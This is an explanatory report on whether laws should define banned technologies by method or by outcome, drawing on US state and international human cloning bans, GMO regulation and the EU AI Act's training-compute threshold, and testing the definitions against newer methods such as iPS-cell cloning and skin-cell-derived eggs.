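# Defining Banned Technologies by Technique or by Outcome: Cloning, Genetic Modification and AI

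## What does it mean to define a technology by technique or by outcome?

Legislators who want to restrict a technology can define it by its method or by the result they want to prevent. Their choice determines what the law still covers once somebody finds another method. Two American state laws on human cloning show the difference. The Michigan Legislature's *Public Health Code* (1998) defines cloning as using nuclear transfer, the method that produced Dolly the sheep, to make a human embryo. The Montana Legislature's *Montana Code Annotated* (2025) prohibits cloning intended to lead to the gestation or birth of a child genetically identical to another embryo, fetus or human being, living or dead.

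A Michigan researcher who makes an embryo by nuclear transfer to harvest its stem cells, without intending a pregnancy, commits a felony. *The Michigan Penal Code* (1998) sets the penalty at up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $10 million, or both. In Montana the same researcher probably breaks no law. *State Laws on Human Cloning*, a 2015 survey in The New Atlantis, a journal hostile to such research, calls the Montana text ambiguous but counts the state among ten that forbid cloning to produce children and allow it for research. Suppose instead that a clinic made a genetic copy of a living person from reprogrammed skin cells, without nuclear transfer. Nobody is known to have done this in humans, but *Cloning Mice and Men* (Kwok, Gates and colleagues, 2010) called for revising bans tied to nuclear transfer because of that prospect. Michigan's definition would not cover the clinic's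 work, because it is tied to nuclear transfer. Montana's would if a court accepted the procedure as "cloning", a word that the state's list of definitions uses but does not define.

Both statutes are anticipatory law, which lawmakers write before anyone uses the technology being restricted. When Michigan legislated in 1998, Dolly was two years old and no human clone existed, so the drafters knew of one working method and had no cases to learn from. Even a skilled drafter cannot prevent some of the problems that later arise with such laws. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses gives the word "mother" as an example in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007). Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who supplied the egg and the woman who gave birth were always the same person, so a lawmaker in 1800 could hardly have thought to ask which of them a custody rule meant.

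### Five kinds of definition

Michigan's definition is technique-based, meaning that it covers a thing because of the method used to make it. Lawyers who work on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) call this "process-based". An outcome-based definition, such as Montana's reference to a genetically identical child, covers a thing because of what it is, what it does or what its maker intends it to do, regardless of how it was made. GMO lawyers call a rule "product-based" when it applies because of the characteristics of the finished organism.

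A purpose definition depends on what the holder intends, and the object itself may be ordinary. The Chemical Weapons Convention counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The treaty text, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) publishes, applies this rule regardless of the chemical's origin or method of production. Chlorine is a disinfectant at a waterworks but a weapon in an artillery shell. A purpose definition could also be called an outcome definition whose outcome has not happened yet, and the boundary between the two kinds is not sharp.

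A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. The EU's AI Act uses training computation as a proxy for whether a general-purpose model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of July 2026).

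The last kind is the permitted list, which names what is allowed and forbids everything else of its kind. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Cloning prohibited* makes it a felony to place anything other than a human egg fertilised by human sperm in a uterus in order to start a pregnancy. The text names no cloning technique, so the ban also covers new ones.

Few statutes define a banned technology purely by technique or purely by outcome. According to the New Atlantis survey, Arkansas requires both a transferred nucleus and an organism "genetically virtually identical" to another, so a prosecutor must prove both a technique and an outcome. Rhode Island forbids nuclear transfer for the purpose of pregnancy and, separately, splitting an embryo to make identical people. A law is narrower when it joins its conditions with "and" than with "or", and that choice matters as much as the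 choice of conditions. Massachusetts banned "reproductive cloning" in 2005 without defining it.

Whether a rule targets a technique or an outcome also depends on what the rule is compared with. Bennett Moses uses the example of a rule that every car must have anti-lock brakes. Its purpose is to make cars stop quickly in bad weather, which should reduce accidents and therefore deaths, and any of these goals could itself become the rule. A required stopping distance looks like an outcome compared with the anti-lock rule, but like one technique among several compared with a rule about deaths, because a car with mediocre brakes might avoid collisions by radar. The most general rule, a duty to preserve human life, would treat all inventions alike but give a car maker no guidance. She advises drafting for the highest goal at which the rule still works in practice. For cloning, nuclear transfer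 is near the bottom of this hierarchy, the genetically identical child is a level or two up, and whatever legislators feared for the child or for everyone else is higher still.

### The science the definitions rely on

An egg and a sperm each carry half a set of chromosomes, and fertilisation joins the halves. In somatic cell nuclear transfer (SCNT), a technician replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell, which already holds a full set. If the egg then starts to divide, the embryo carries the nuclear DNA of whoever supplied the body cell. The laboratory work up to this point is the same whether a doctor then places the embryo in a uterus, which is how Dolly was born in July 1996, or a laboratory takes it apart after a few days for its stem cells. People call the first "reproductive" and the second "therapeutic" or "research" cloning, names that *The global governance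 of human cloning* describes as common but not scientifically accurate. The copy is slightly inexact, because the egg keeps a little DNA of its own in the mitochondria, outside the nucleus. A defence lawyer in Montana could try to argue that a clone therefore falls outside the definition, since the wording there is "genetically identical", not "nearly" identical.

Genetic modification changes an organism's DNA without copying the whole organism. The older way is to insert a gene, often from another species. Maize that makes its own insecticide, for example, carries a gene from a soil bacterium. Early insertion methods gave breeders little control over where the gene landed in the maize genome. With editing tools such as CRISPR, a guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA, and the cell repairs the cut, often losing or changing a few letters. The finished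 plant need not contain any foreign DNA. Its altered letters can be the same ones that chance mutation might have produced, in which case nothing in the plant shows whether it was edited.

Training compute is the total number of multiplications and additions, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train an AI model. A developer feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers to reduce the error, over and over. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 317 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and ten thousand such chips would need under twelve days. Training compute doesn't measure the quality of the data or the training method, or what anyone does with the model afterwards. Article 51 evidently takes these limits into account, since it requires the Commission to amend the threshold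 when necessary in light of better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

### Missing some cases and catching others

A rule is under-inclusive when it leaves out cases that fall within its purpose, and over-inclusive when it covers cases that fall outside that purpose. Bennett Moses stresses that both are relative to a goal, so a rule with several goals can fit one well and another badly.

Suppose a town wants quiet mornings, so its council bans the use of petrol leaf blowers before nine o'clock. The town has ten blowers at the time, all petrol and all loud, so the rule covers exactly the blowers it should. Five years later the rule is unchanged, but two owners have fitted good silencers and the shops have sold six battery blowers, four of them as loud as the old machines. Of the town's sixteen blowers, twelve are now loud. The rule stops eight of these and misses four, which is under-inclusion.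 It also stops the two quiet petrol blowers, which is over-inclusion.

The council could rewrite its rule in several ways. A limit of 65 decibels at the neighbour's fence would sort all sixteen machines correctly, but someone would have to measure the noise while the machine was running, and by then it would have woken the neighbour. A cap on motor power is easy to check from the label, but it would ban powerful quiet machines and allow weak noisy ones. A ban on blowing leaves with intent to wake the neighbours would apply to almost nobody. Allowing only rakes and brooms would prevent nearly all the noise, but it would also ban every quiet machine, including any invented later.

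Drafters deliberately accept some misfit between a rule and its purpose because a crude rule is easier to understand and enforce. Bennett Moses argues that the misfit caused by a new technology is different, because nobody chose it and it upsets whatever balance the drafters had struck.

Even a law that lists what is permitted can leave gaps. Illinois allows the transfer of a fertilised egg, and on a natural reading this covers an embryo that a laboratory splits in two to make twins, since it is still the product of fertilisation. The New Atlantis notes that legislators often overlook this form of cloning. *Solones, Solo Reproduction and Vice* considers another gap, involving a child with a single genetic parent. Australia and Singapore both ban cloning but exempt embryos that come from a human egg and human sperm, and neither country's exemption requires the egg and sperm to come from different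 people.

### The same definition, different consequences

A definition determines what a rule covers. Debates about "banning" a technology often confuse this with how the rule treats the things it covers. From here on, a "trigger" is the fact that brings something under a rule, whether the rule then forbids it, licenses it or only requires a report.

Legal treatment of nuclear transfer has varied widely. In Michigan, using it can lead to prison. In Britain, as *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning* recounts, the fertility regulator responded to the cloning of Dolly the sheep by declaring that the technique needed a licence under existing law and that it would issue none for treating patients. The same technique therefore triggered both a licensing rule for research there and, in effect, a ban in the clinic.

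A company whose model crosses the EU's compute threshold may still sell it, but must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The company may also contest the systemic-risk label by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

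Most rules on GMOs and AI trigger oversight, which means a developer applies, notifies or reports, and an official reviews the case. There are exceptions, such as the AI Act's chapter of prohibited practices. Cloning laws are mostly bans, which limits how much we can learn by comparing them with rules on GMOs and AI. A definition that covers too much may be good enough for a reporting duty, where it only adds some paperwork, even if it is too blunt for a ban, where it would stop harmless work altogether. Officials who receive notifications also learn where the definition fits badly, while a ban that nobody openly breaks produces no such information.

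Definitions of cloning have also faced less pressure than definitions of genetic modification or AI. Plant breeders and AI companies stand to gain or lose money depending on whether a rule covers them, and they work close to its limits every day. Hardly anyone has tried to clone a child. If a cloning definition still looks sound after a quarter of a century, that may be because no one has tried hard to get around it.

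### Three tests

Any of these definitions can be judged by whether it misses new methods that do the same harm, whether it covers harmless ones, and whether somebody can check compliance before the harm occurs.

Michigan's wording does badly on the first question. The answer to the second depends on whether one thinks making a cloned embryo for research is itself a harm. Michigan and Montana disagree about that, and better drafting can't resolve the disagreement. Michigan's wording does best on the third question, since an inspector can establish whether a laboratory is moving nuclei into eggs long before anyone is pregnant. Montana's wording copes far better with new methods but is harder to check. A prosecutor has to prove what somebody intended or wait for a pregnancy, when a genetic test could settle the matter but the law has already failed to prevent the pregnancy.

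The third question sorts the other technologies in a similar way. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, but can measure a model's abilities only once some version of it exists. Edited plants present the reverse problem, because an inspector can study the finished plant closely and may still be unable to tell how the breeder made it.

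## Why would a legislature name the method and not the harm?

American drafters have usually named the method. US bills against human cloning almost always use a technical definition, while other countries often prefer a broader, conceptual one, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. Representative Andy Harris's 2013 bill, for example, defined human cloning by nuclear transfer. Canada's 2004 law makes it a crime to create a human clone "by using any technique". The Canadian wording covers new methods better, so the American approach needs a defence. There are several arguments for it, some much stronger than others.

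### Fair notice

A criminal statute has to let people work out in advance what could send them to prison. American courts refuse to enforce one if people of ordinary intelligence would have to guess at its meaning. In *Lifchez v. Hartigan* (1990), a federal court in Illinois struck down a state ban on fetal experimentation partly because doctors could not tell which fertility procedures counted as experiments. A ban on moving a nucleus into an egg is clearer, because a biologist knows whether she has done it.

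A ban on "cloning" that doesn't define the term leaves unclear what is illegal, because biologists also use the word for copying a stretch of DNA or growing a line of identical cells. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised President Clinton after the birth of Dolly, reviewed the first wave of cloning bills in 1997. The *Legal and Policy Considerations* chapter of its report lists two, in South Carolina and New York, that might have accidentally banned research on cloned cells or tissue.

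The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why more careful drafting can't remove this problem. General words have a core of clear cases and a fringe where competent speakers disagree, which he called their open texture. If a park bans vehicles, the ban clearly covers a bus, but people may disagree about a child's toy car with an electric motor. The drafter never thought about toy cars and, more importantly, never decided how much quiet to give up for the children's fun, so the judge has no hidden intention to discover and has to make that choice.

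A legislator who voted in 1997 to ban "cloning a human being" had probably not decided whether splitting an embryo, to give an infertile couple two chances at pregnancy, was the same wrong. If a doctor were prosecuted for it, a judge would have to decide, and the doctor would learn only at trial whether the procedure was illegal. Britain's Quintavalle case, about whether a statute written for fertilised embryos covered cloned ones, arose from a similar gap.

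Fair notice is a reason to write a ban precisely, but a drafter can describe a result precisely too. Canadian law defines a human clone as an embryo that, because of laboratory manipulation, carries a double set of chromosomes from a single person. A geneticist could apply this about as confidently as the Harris definition. Fair notice does count against broad, vague wording. A 1973 Minnesota statute forbids experiments on "a living human conceptus" except to protect it, which seems to rule out destroying cloned embryos for research. The New Atlantis reports that the state's researchers do not read it that way.

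### Acting before there is a child

A law that names nuclear transfer can stop a clinic before any pregnancy. NBAC considered relying on malpractice suits instead and found them inadequate. The people entitled to sue would mostly be the parents who had urgently asked for the procedure. The child could also sue, but only if someone other than the parents took up the case. If a law applies only after a child is born with the harm, there may never be a complaint.

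Enforcing a ban on a method still requires finding out what happens in the laboratory. NBAC repeated a biologist's estimate that at least ten American fertility clinics had the technology to attempt cloning. Federal law already made clinics report their pregnancy success rates, so NBAC expected to be able to identify any that tried. But success rates describe attempts already made, and a clinic transferring nuclei looks like any other clinic from outside. Training compute is easier to observe, because a large training run needs thousands of chips.

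The drawback of banning an earlier step is that the law stops more people who would never have taken the next one, such as the Michigan researcher who wants stem cells but does not intend to start a pregnancy.

### One known method, one agreed harm

In 1997 scientists knew one way to copy an adult mammal, somatic cell nuclear transfer (SCNT), and the National Bioethics Advisory Commission based its advice on that method. The ban the commission discussed would apply only to using SCNT to create a child, so it would not cover cloned embryos made for research or a child copied by another method.

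The choice depended partly on what the commissioners could agree on. They agreed that the procedure was too dangerous for the child and that this was reason enough for a ban. They could not agree on the objections about identity, family and dignity, which they described as partly speculative and partly theological. Physical danger depends on the procedure, so a definition that names the procedure fits a safety argument well. An objection to genetic copying itself would apply to every method of copying, so a ban based on it should have named the copy.

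NBAC also had a constitutional reason to be cautious. If a court treated cloning as procreation, the government would have to show a compelling purpose and restrict cloning as narrowly as possible. A ban on one dangerous procedure would probably survive that test more easily than a ban on having a particular kind of child.

Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) helps to show how fragile the safety argument for banning cloning was. Schauer treats a rule as a generalisation that people agree to follow even where it fails. A restaurant bans dogs because dogs tend to annoy diners. Some dogs behave perfectly and some diners do not, but the waiter turns away even a quiet dog, because judging each animal separately would mean having no rule. The restaurant's generalisation rests on experience with many dogs, whereas the National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC) was generalising about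 human births from experiments on animals. Later evidence might therefore show that nuclear transfer had become safe, or that some other method was just as dangerous.

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission called for a sunset clause, under which the ban would expire after a set number of years or when a review body recommended it, and described some such mechanism as "absolutely needed". Senator Dianne Feinstein's 1998 bill would have lapsed after ten years. But a sunset clause doesn't extend a ban to a rival method that appears in its second year. The commission noticed that problem too, and remarked that international declarations about human dignity, though easy to dismiss as vague, might prove more inclusive than narrow scientific definitions.

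### Holding a coalition together

People who dislike a technology for different reasons can sometimes agree on a narrow text. Members of the National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC) did, but bills in Congress failed even though legislators largely agreed on the technique.

In 2001 the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 for Dave Weldon's bill to ban creating any cloned human embryo. The House passed it again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House voted 213 to 204 against Diana DeGette's bill, which would have banned only transferring a cloned human embryo to a uterus.

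The two sides disagreed, as Michigan and Montana do, about making cloned embryos for research. A ban on the technique itself loses the votes of those who support the research. A ban only on transferring a cloned embryo to a uterus allows the research, but critics called such bills "clone-and-kill" because they would leave freezing or destroying the embryo as the only lawful options. In 2001 Representative Brian Kerns proposed banning cloning procedures carried out with the intent of implanting the result. His proposal would have neither forbidden nor required the destruction of embryos, but it also failed. Legislators can postpone an argument about why a technique is wrong by naming it in a ban, but only if everyone wants to stop it at the same step.

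### When is it worth deciding in advance?

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) classifies laws by whether their content is decided before or after people act. A speed limit is a rule because the legislature sets the number before anyone drives. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a judge decides afterwards what was reasonable. Rules usually take more work to make, but standards take more work to use, since each driver has to predict the judge's decision and each court has to work out the answer. The case for a rule therefore gets stronger the more people it will govern, because the legislature does the extra work once and the rule saves effort each time it is used.

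By that reasoning, a technology nobody has used is a poor candidate for a detailed rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detailed cloning ban costs $1 million more to prepare than a law against "unreasonably dangerous reproductive procedures", and that the vaguer law costs an extra $50,000 in legal advice each time a clinic considers cloning. The detailed ban would recover its extra cost once twenty clinics had considered cloning, but legislators in 1997 might have expected only three to do so, or none.

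Kaplow's other consideration favours the rule, because people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can find out cheaply, before acting, what it requires. Suppose three clinics are tempted and each attempt would do $5 million of harm. The standard deters one of them, while the other two persuade themselves that a judge will take their side. It then costs $10.15 million, for two attempts and legal advice to all three clinics. A rule that names nuclear transfer, and deters everybody it covers, costs $1 million. If one clinic switches to a method outside the definition, the rule costs $6 million, which is still less than the standard. If two switch, it costs $11 million, which is more.

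Whether it makes sense to ban a technique rather than an outcome depends heavily on how many people could and would switch to another technique. In 1997 nobody could, because there was no other way to clone an adult. The technique-based rule therefore looks sensible for its date, and a legislature has reason to review it once another method becomes available.

Kaplow's trade-off does not settle the choice between method and harm, because a legislature can define an outcome in advance as easily as a technique. A ban on gestating a genetically identical child, with every term defined, is also a rule in his sense. He treats when a law's content is set as a separate question from how detailed the law should be. Naming a technique mainly makes the law easier to apply, since a clinic's lawyer only has to ask what the laboratory does.

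Leaving the decision to a court is also less useful than usual for reproductive cloning. A standard normally lets the court use facts that the legislature lacked, but here many of those facts would come from the medical history of the first cloned child.

NBAC discussed letting committees decide case by case, after the statute passed but before any harm occurred. Congress could extend the existing protections for human research subjects to all research, so that a committee would review each proposal before the work began. NBAC called this a robust response to unanticipated technologies, but warned that the committees were overworked and short of expertise, and that a clinic could avoid review by calling its work treatment rather than research.

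The United States already had something similar for inheritable changes to human DNA. A federal advisory committee announced that it would "not at present entertain" such proposals, and for ten years this worked as a ban. Germany and Denmark made the same interventions a crime, whereas the American committee could end its policy by agreeing to consider an application.

### The argument over technology-neutral law

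Lawyers have debated this choice more in copyright and surveillance law. Supporters of "technology-neutral" law want statutes to describe general characteristics, so that a new device falls under the same rule as the old one. Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, gives the usual argument for it in copyright, which is that neutral statutes treat old and new technologies equally and need fewer revisions.

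The legal scholar Orin Kerr makes a different argument, about evasion. He defends the rule that people lose constitutional privacy protection for information they give to a third party such as a bank. According to the Cato Institute's *Kerr Defends Third Party Doctrine*, he argues that a neutral doctrine stops criminals from using new technology to upset the balance between security and privacy. A clinic could similarly change its cloning method only to fall outside a ban's definition.

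Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, calls technology-neutral drafting "suboptimal and often self-defeating". His evidence is American copyright law, which Congress had organised around neutral default rules for four decades. He finds many revisions over that time, and inconsistent treatment of technologies that were the same in substance. Linford accepts much of this but blames some of the errors on judges who did not apply the principle faithfully. That is a fair defence of the principle, but it is less useful to drafters, who have to allow for judges making such errors.

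Paul Ohm argued against technology-neutral surveillance statutes in *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology*, a 2010 symposium issue of the Texas Law Review. He and Greenberg both worry that general wording extends a law to things nobody debated. In a mild example from NBAC, Medicare, the American health insurance programme for people over 65, in theory had to cover pregnancies once hormone treatment made pregnancy possible after menopause.

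Canada's cloning definition may have a more serious flaw. As written, it covers an embryo whose egg and sperm came from the same person, which Australia and Singapore appear to exempt. The resulting child would not be a copy of that person, because forming eggs and sperm reshuffles the genes. Canadians might want to ban this too, but it is a different question from cloning.

Bennett Moses writes that new technology can create a need for a new rule, or leave an old one uncertain, too wide or too narrow, or obsolete. NBAC found an example of uncertainty in New Hampshire, which limited in vitro fertilisation to participants over 21. It was unclear whether cloning counted as fertilisation. If it did, the age limit might have prevented anyone from using a child's DNA.

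A ban that names a technique misses new methods, as Michigan's would, and becomes obsolete when people abandon the technique or it turns out to be safe. Broad wording lasts longer, but its limits are less clear and it sometimes covers too much. In a criminal ban, that means punishing conduct legislators never considered. A ban that covers too little leaves a harm lawful until legislators act, which is worse when the harm is irreversible.

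When a ban's wording goes out of date, elected legislators at least get to decide what the law should cover, but they may not act. Members of Congress introduced bills to ban cloning from 1997 to 2013, and none became law.

Greenberg proposes that legislatures write laws for the technologies they know, in terms general enough to cover variations within each field, and leave courts and agencies to decide whether those laws apply to something new. According to Linford, Greenberg would also require a compulsory licence for a new technology that fits no category, as a middle course between free use and an injunction that closes the business. A cloning law on that model would name nuclear transfer and require a permit for any other way of producing a genetic copy until an agency had ruled on it. Linford doubts that Congress could be persuaded to pass Greenberg's copyright proposal.

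## How have cloning bans written around nuclear transfer aged?

Some older embryo laws had failed to clearly cover nuclear transfer before any legislature wrote a ban around it. *Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) surveyed thirty countries and found laws whose drafters had assumed that every embryo begins with fertilisation. Sweden's 1991 Act covered experiments on "fertilised ova". Nuclear transfer puts a skin cell's nucleus into an egg without fertilisation, so a Swedish court could apply the Act to it only by stretching the words. Spain's 1988 law was broad enough to cover the method used to create Dolly the sheep, who was announced more than eight years later. It made it an offence to create human beings by cloning "in any of the variants", or by any other procedure that could produce several identical people.

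Finland legislated in 1999, two years after the announcement of Dolly the sheep, but still defined an embryo as the result of fertilisation. Its ban on research aimed at cloning a human being covers an attempt to produce a child, but may not cover cloned embryos made for research. Pattinson and Caulfield warn against exaggerating such gaps, because courts are likely to interpret old wording according to its purpose, as Britain's House of Lords did. American judges have less room to do that with a criminal ban, because criminal laws must give fair notice of what they prohibit.

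American legislators wrote their cloning bans after Dolly, and most named nuclear transfer, the method that produced her. No birth of a cloned child has been confirmed, so no court has applied any of these bans to one. The only way to assess how they have aged is to compare their wording with later methods, and a court might read that wording differently.

### What each law counts as cloning

The definitions below fall into several families. Michigan's and Montana's come from the 2025 codes, and Iowa's was unchanged in the 2026 code. Arkansas's full definition is in Justia's *2018 Arkansas Code*. For Maryland, New Jersey, Missouri, Illinois and Connecticut, I use the wording The New Atlantis printed in 2015, and for Canada and the Council of Europe, the wording Pattinson and Caulfield quoted in 2004. Lawmakers may have amended the older texts since.

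| Law | Operative words | Text as of |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | "human somatic cell nuclear transfer technology to produce a human embryo" | 2025 |
| Iowa | "human asexual reproduction, using somatic cell nuclear transfer, for implantation" | 2026 |
| Arkansas | putting a body cell's genetic material into an emptied egg, to produce an organism "genetically virtually identical" to another | 2018 |
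| Rhode Island | nuclear transfer to start a pregnancy, or making identical people "by dividing a blastocyst, zygote, or embryo" | expired 2017 |
| Montana | cloning intended to produce "a child who is genetically identical" to another embryo, fetus or person | 2025 |
| Maryland | replicating a person through "a precise genetic copy of nuclear human DNA" | 2015 |
| New Jersey | "cultivating a cell" through "the egg, embryo, fetal and newborn stages" | 2015 |
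| Missouri and Illinois | putting into a uterus "anything other than the product of fertilization" | 2015 |
| Connecticut | making a living person's "complete set of genetic material" develop "after gastrulation commences" | 2015 |
| Canada | an embryo with "a diploid set of chromosomes obtained from a single" person, fetus or embryo | 2004 |
| Council of Europe protocol | creating a human being "sharing with another the same nuclear gene set" | 1998 |

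Drafters who define cloning by identity have to decide how exact the copy must be, because a nuclear-transfer clone gets its mitochondrial DNA from the egg. The Council of Europe and Maryland refer only to the genes in the nucleus, and Arkansas uses the word "virtually". Montana does neither. Its legislature amended the law's list of definitions in 2023, and the list now refers to another part of the code for the meaning of "female" but still does not define "human cloning".

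Connecticut's ban, whose wording The New Atlantis calls somewhat bizarre, lets researchers work on a cloned embryo until gastrulation, about two weeks after fertilisation, when its cells form the three layers that later become the body. The ban's reference to copying a "living" person probably matters more than the limit at gastrulation. Taken literally, the ban doesn't cover a clinic that copies a dead child from frozen cells, and grieving parents are among the likelier customers for cloning. Montana, Canada and the Council of Europe all mention the dead expressly.

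Two published readings of New Jersey's definition of cloning contradict each other. *The Radical Agenda of Human Cloners* (2005), from the Center for Bioethics and Culture, which opposes cloning, argued that the law purports to ban cloning while letting researchers create cloned fetuses and experiment on them. The New Atlantis, which also opposes the research, reads the same law as requiring laboratories to freeze or destroy every cloned embryo. The grammar favours the first reading, because the definition joins the stages of development with "and", and a fetus that a researcher destroys at eight months has never passed through the newborn stage. A charge of attempted cloning might also fail, since a researcher who planned to end the pregnancy never intended to produce a newborn.

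Legislators began adjusting bans that named nuclear transfer within five years of Dolly's public debut. A laboratory can put a human nucleus into an egg from another species. Michigan's ban appears not to cover this, because its definition describes the resulting embryo as "a human egg cell". California's first ban, in 1997, also mentioned only human eggs until the legislature added nonhuman ones in 2002. North Dakota in 2003 and South Dakota in 2004 extended their bans to organisms whose genetic constitution is "predominantly human", presumably for the same reason. These amendments covered a variation on nuclear transfer, but not a method that puts no nucleus into an egg.

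### Mice grown from reprogrammed cells

An induced pluripotent stem cell, or iPS cell, is an adult cell reprogrammed so that it can become any cell type in the body. In 2009, the year Montana passed its ban, teams in China and the United States announced live mice grown entirely from such cells. They used tetraploid complementation, a technique that mouse geneticists had already applied to embryonic stem cells.

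Tetraploid complementation gives the iPS cells a placenta from another embryo. A technician takes an ordinary mouse embryo at the two-cell stage and fuses the two cells with an electric pulse. The resulting cell is tetraploid, meaning it has four sets of chromosomes instead of two. It divides and after a few days becomes a blastocyst, a hollow ball of cells. Tetraploid cells can build the placenta and yolk sac but cannot produce a whole animal. The technician injects a few iPS cells into the blastocyst and transfers it to a surrogate mouse. Denker (2012) explains in *Time to Reconsider Stem Cell Induction Strategies* that the animal that is born consists entirely of descendants of the injected cells.

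The pup is therefore a genetic copy of the mouse that supplied the original skin cell. In one respect it is a closer copy than Dolly was, since its mitochondria also come from the donor and not from a stranger's egg. (Early reprogramming methods left extra genes in the cells, which pulls the other way.)

Nobody has shown that this works in humans. According to *Research and therapy with induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs)*, ordinary human iPS cells resemble a later stage of mouse development, and mouse cells from that stage are poor at forming part of an animal. Laboratories can convert human cells to an earlier, "naïve" state, which might make them better at it. Denker points out that the experiment would be unethical, so there are no direct data, and claims either way are extrapolated from gene activity. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Live mice and sperm-both from stem cells-create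 new social and ethical challenges* reports that scientists in both countries said people should not use the new methods for human reproduction.

*Research and therapy with induced pluripotent stem cells* also asserts, wrongly, that human reproductive cloning by any method is illegal worldwide. The United States has no federal ban, and in 2015 The New Atlantis found no cloning ban in most states. Several of the state bans it did find applied only if nuclear transfer was used.

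Kwok and colleagues responded to the mice in 2010 by comparing existing laws and recommendations, which were variously based on nuclear transfer, genetic identity, replication, transfer to a uterus and asexual reproduction. They recommended prohibiting one act, implanting in a human or non-human uterus "a totipotent entity that is nearly identical genetically" to a human being who exists or has existed. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning* describes the proposed ban and names the bioethicist Bernard Lo as the group's leader.

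Each part of this wording deals with a known weakness. "Nearly" covers clones whose mitochondrial DNA differs from the original's, and "previously existing" covers clones of the dead. The ban applies at implantation, so it doesn't restrict laboratory research. "Totipotent entity" covers anything that can grow into a whole organism, however it was made.

That phrase is also the part most open to challenge. Biologists mostly use "totipotent" for single cells, and a blastocyst is a group of cells, most of which can no longer produce a whole organism alone. Denker argues that nobody can draw a sharp line between totipotent cells and the pluripotent cells that laboratories routinely grow. A defence lawyer could argue either point, though a judge would probably accept that a ball of cells capable of becoming a baby is the right kind of "entity". The proposal also refers only to a "uterus", while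 Iowa's older definition adds a "substitute for a woman's uterus", which would include an artificial womb.

Method-neutral wording was available before the mouse experiments. In 2005 Indiana defined cloning as using "asexual reproduction to create or grow a human embryo" from the cells of a genetically identical human, a definition that does not require nuclear transfer. The law applies mainly to hospitals and state institutions, however, so a private clinic could probably ignore it. The Alabama Legislature's *HB380*, a bill from 2025, still starts its definition with genetic material placed in an emptied egg, in almost exactly the words Arkansas enacted in 2003.

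### An egg with a skin cell's chromosomes

In September 2025 a team led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov at Oregon Health & Science University reported in *Nature Communications* an experiment that begins with nuclear transfer, as cloning does, and ends with fertilisation. The team replaced the nuclei of donated human eggs with nuclei from skin cells. A skin cell has 46 chromosomes, but an egg needs to contribute only 23, so half had to be removed. Inside the eggs, the skin cells' chromosomes prepared to divide without first copying themselves. The team then injected sperm. Ordinary eggs would have resumed dividing, but these did not, so the researchers used a drug to restart division. The eggs then expelled about half of the skin cells' chromosomes, and the rest joined the 23 from the sperm.

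The researchers produced 82 such eggs. Most of the embryos stopped growing at four to eight cells. About 9 per cent, or roughly seven, reached the blastocyst stage on the sixth day, and the team grew none beyond that. The embryos had abnormal chromosomes because the halving was random. An egg can keep 23 chromosomes and still have both copies of one and neither copy of another. If each chromosome had an even and independent chance of going to either side, about one egg in eight million would keep exactly one of every pair.

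The researchers called the work a proof of concept. If they can solve the chromosome problem, a woman without eggs could have a genetically related child, and two men could have a child related to both of them. The child would have two genetic parents, so would not be a clone.

*Stem Cell Research and Cloning for Human Reproduction* (Payne, 2010) raised this legal difficulty fifteen years earlier. Scientists were already trying to make eggs and sperm from stem cells, sometimes using nuclear transfer. Payne warned that American cloning laws might stop infertile people and same-sex couples from using the resulting eggs and sperm, and asked whether such a ban would infringe their reproductive rights. The Oregon team worked in a state where The New Atlantis found no cloning ban, but the same experiment could have been a felony in Michigan.

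### Five definitions against four methods

The table below compares five definitions with the methods described so far. It assumes that a clinic transfers the result to a woman's uterus to start a pregnancy, and that the sperm for the skin-cell egg comes from someone other than the skin donor. The interpretations are this report's own, based on the wording of the statutes, except where the discussion names a source.

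| Definition | Nuclear-transfer clone | iPS clone | Split embryo | Fertilised skin-cell egg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Is the child a genetic copy?* | *yes, of the donor* | *yes, of the donor* | *only of its twin* | *no* |
| Michigan: embryo made by nuclear transfer | covered | not covered | not covered | probably covered |
| Montana: genetically identical child | covered | covered if it is "cloning" | probably covered | not covered |
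| Missouri and Illinois: anything but a fertilised egg | covered | probably covered | not covered | probably not covered |
| Connecticut: a living person's full gene set past gastrulation | covered if the donor is alive | covered if the donor is alive | probably not covered | not covered |
| Canada: full chromosome set from one source | covered | covered | covered | not covered |

All five definitions cover the method that their drafters knew, with Connecticut's exception for a dead donor.

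Michigan's definition does not cover the iPS clone. Neither do Iowa's and Arkansas's, which also require nuclear transfer. New Jersey's may not either, because it requires the cell to pass through "the egg, embryo, fetal and newborn stages", and an iPS cell never goes through an egg stage. Canada's definition does cover the iPS clone, partly by luck. It requires "the manipulation of human reproductive material or an *in vitro* embryo", and tetraploid complementation involves manipulating the helper embryo.

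Under the Missouri and Illinois bans, a clinic could argue that it had transferred "the product of fertilization", because the helper embryo is a fertilised egg to which a technician has added cells. A prosecutor would answer that everything that would become the child came from a skin cell and that only the placenta came from the fertilised egg. The prosecutor has the better case, but a drafter in 2006 had no reason to expect the argument.

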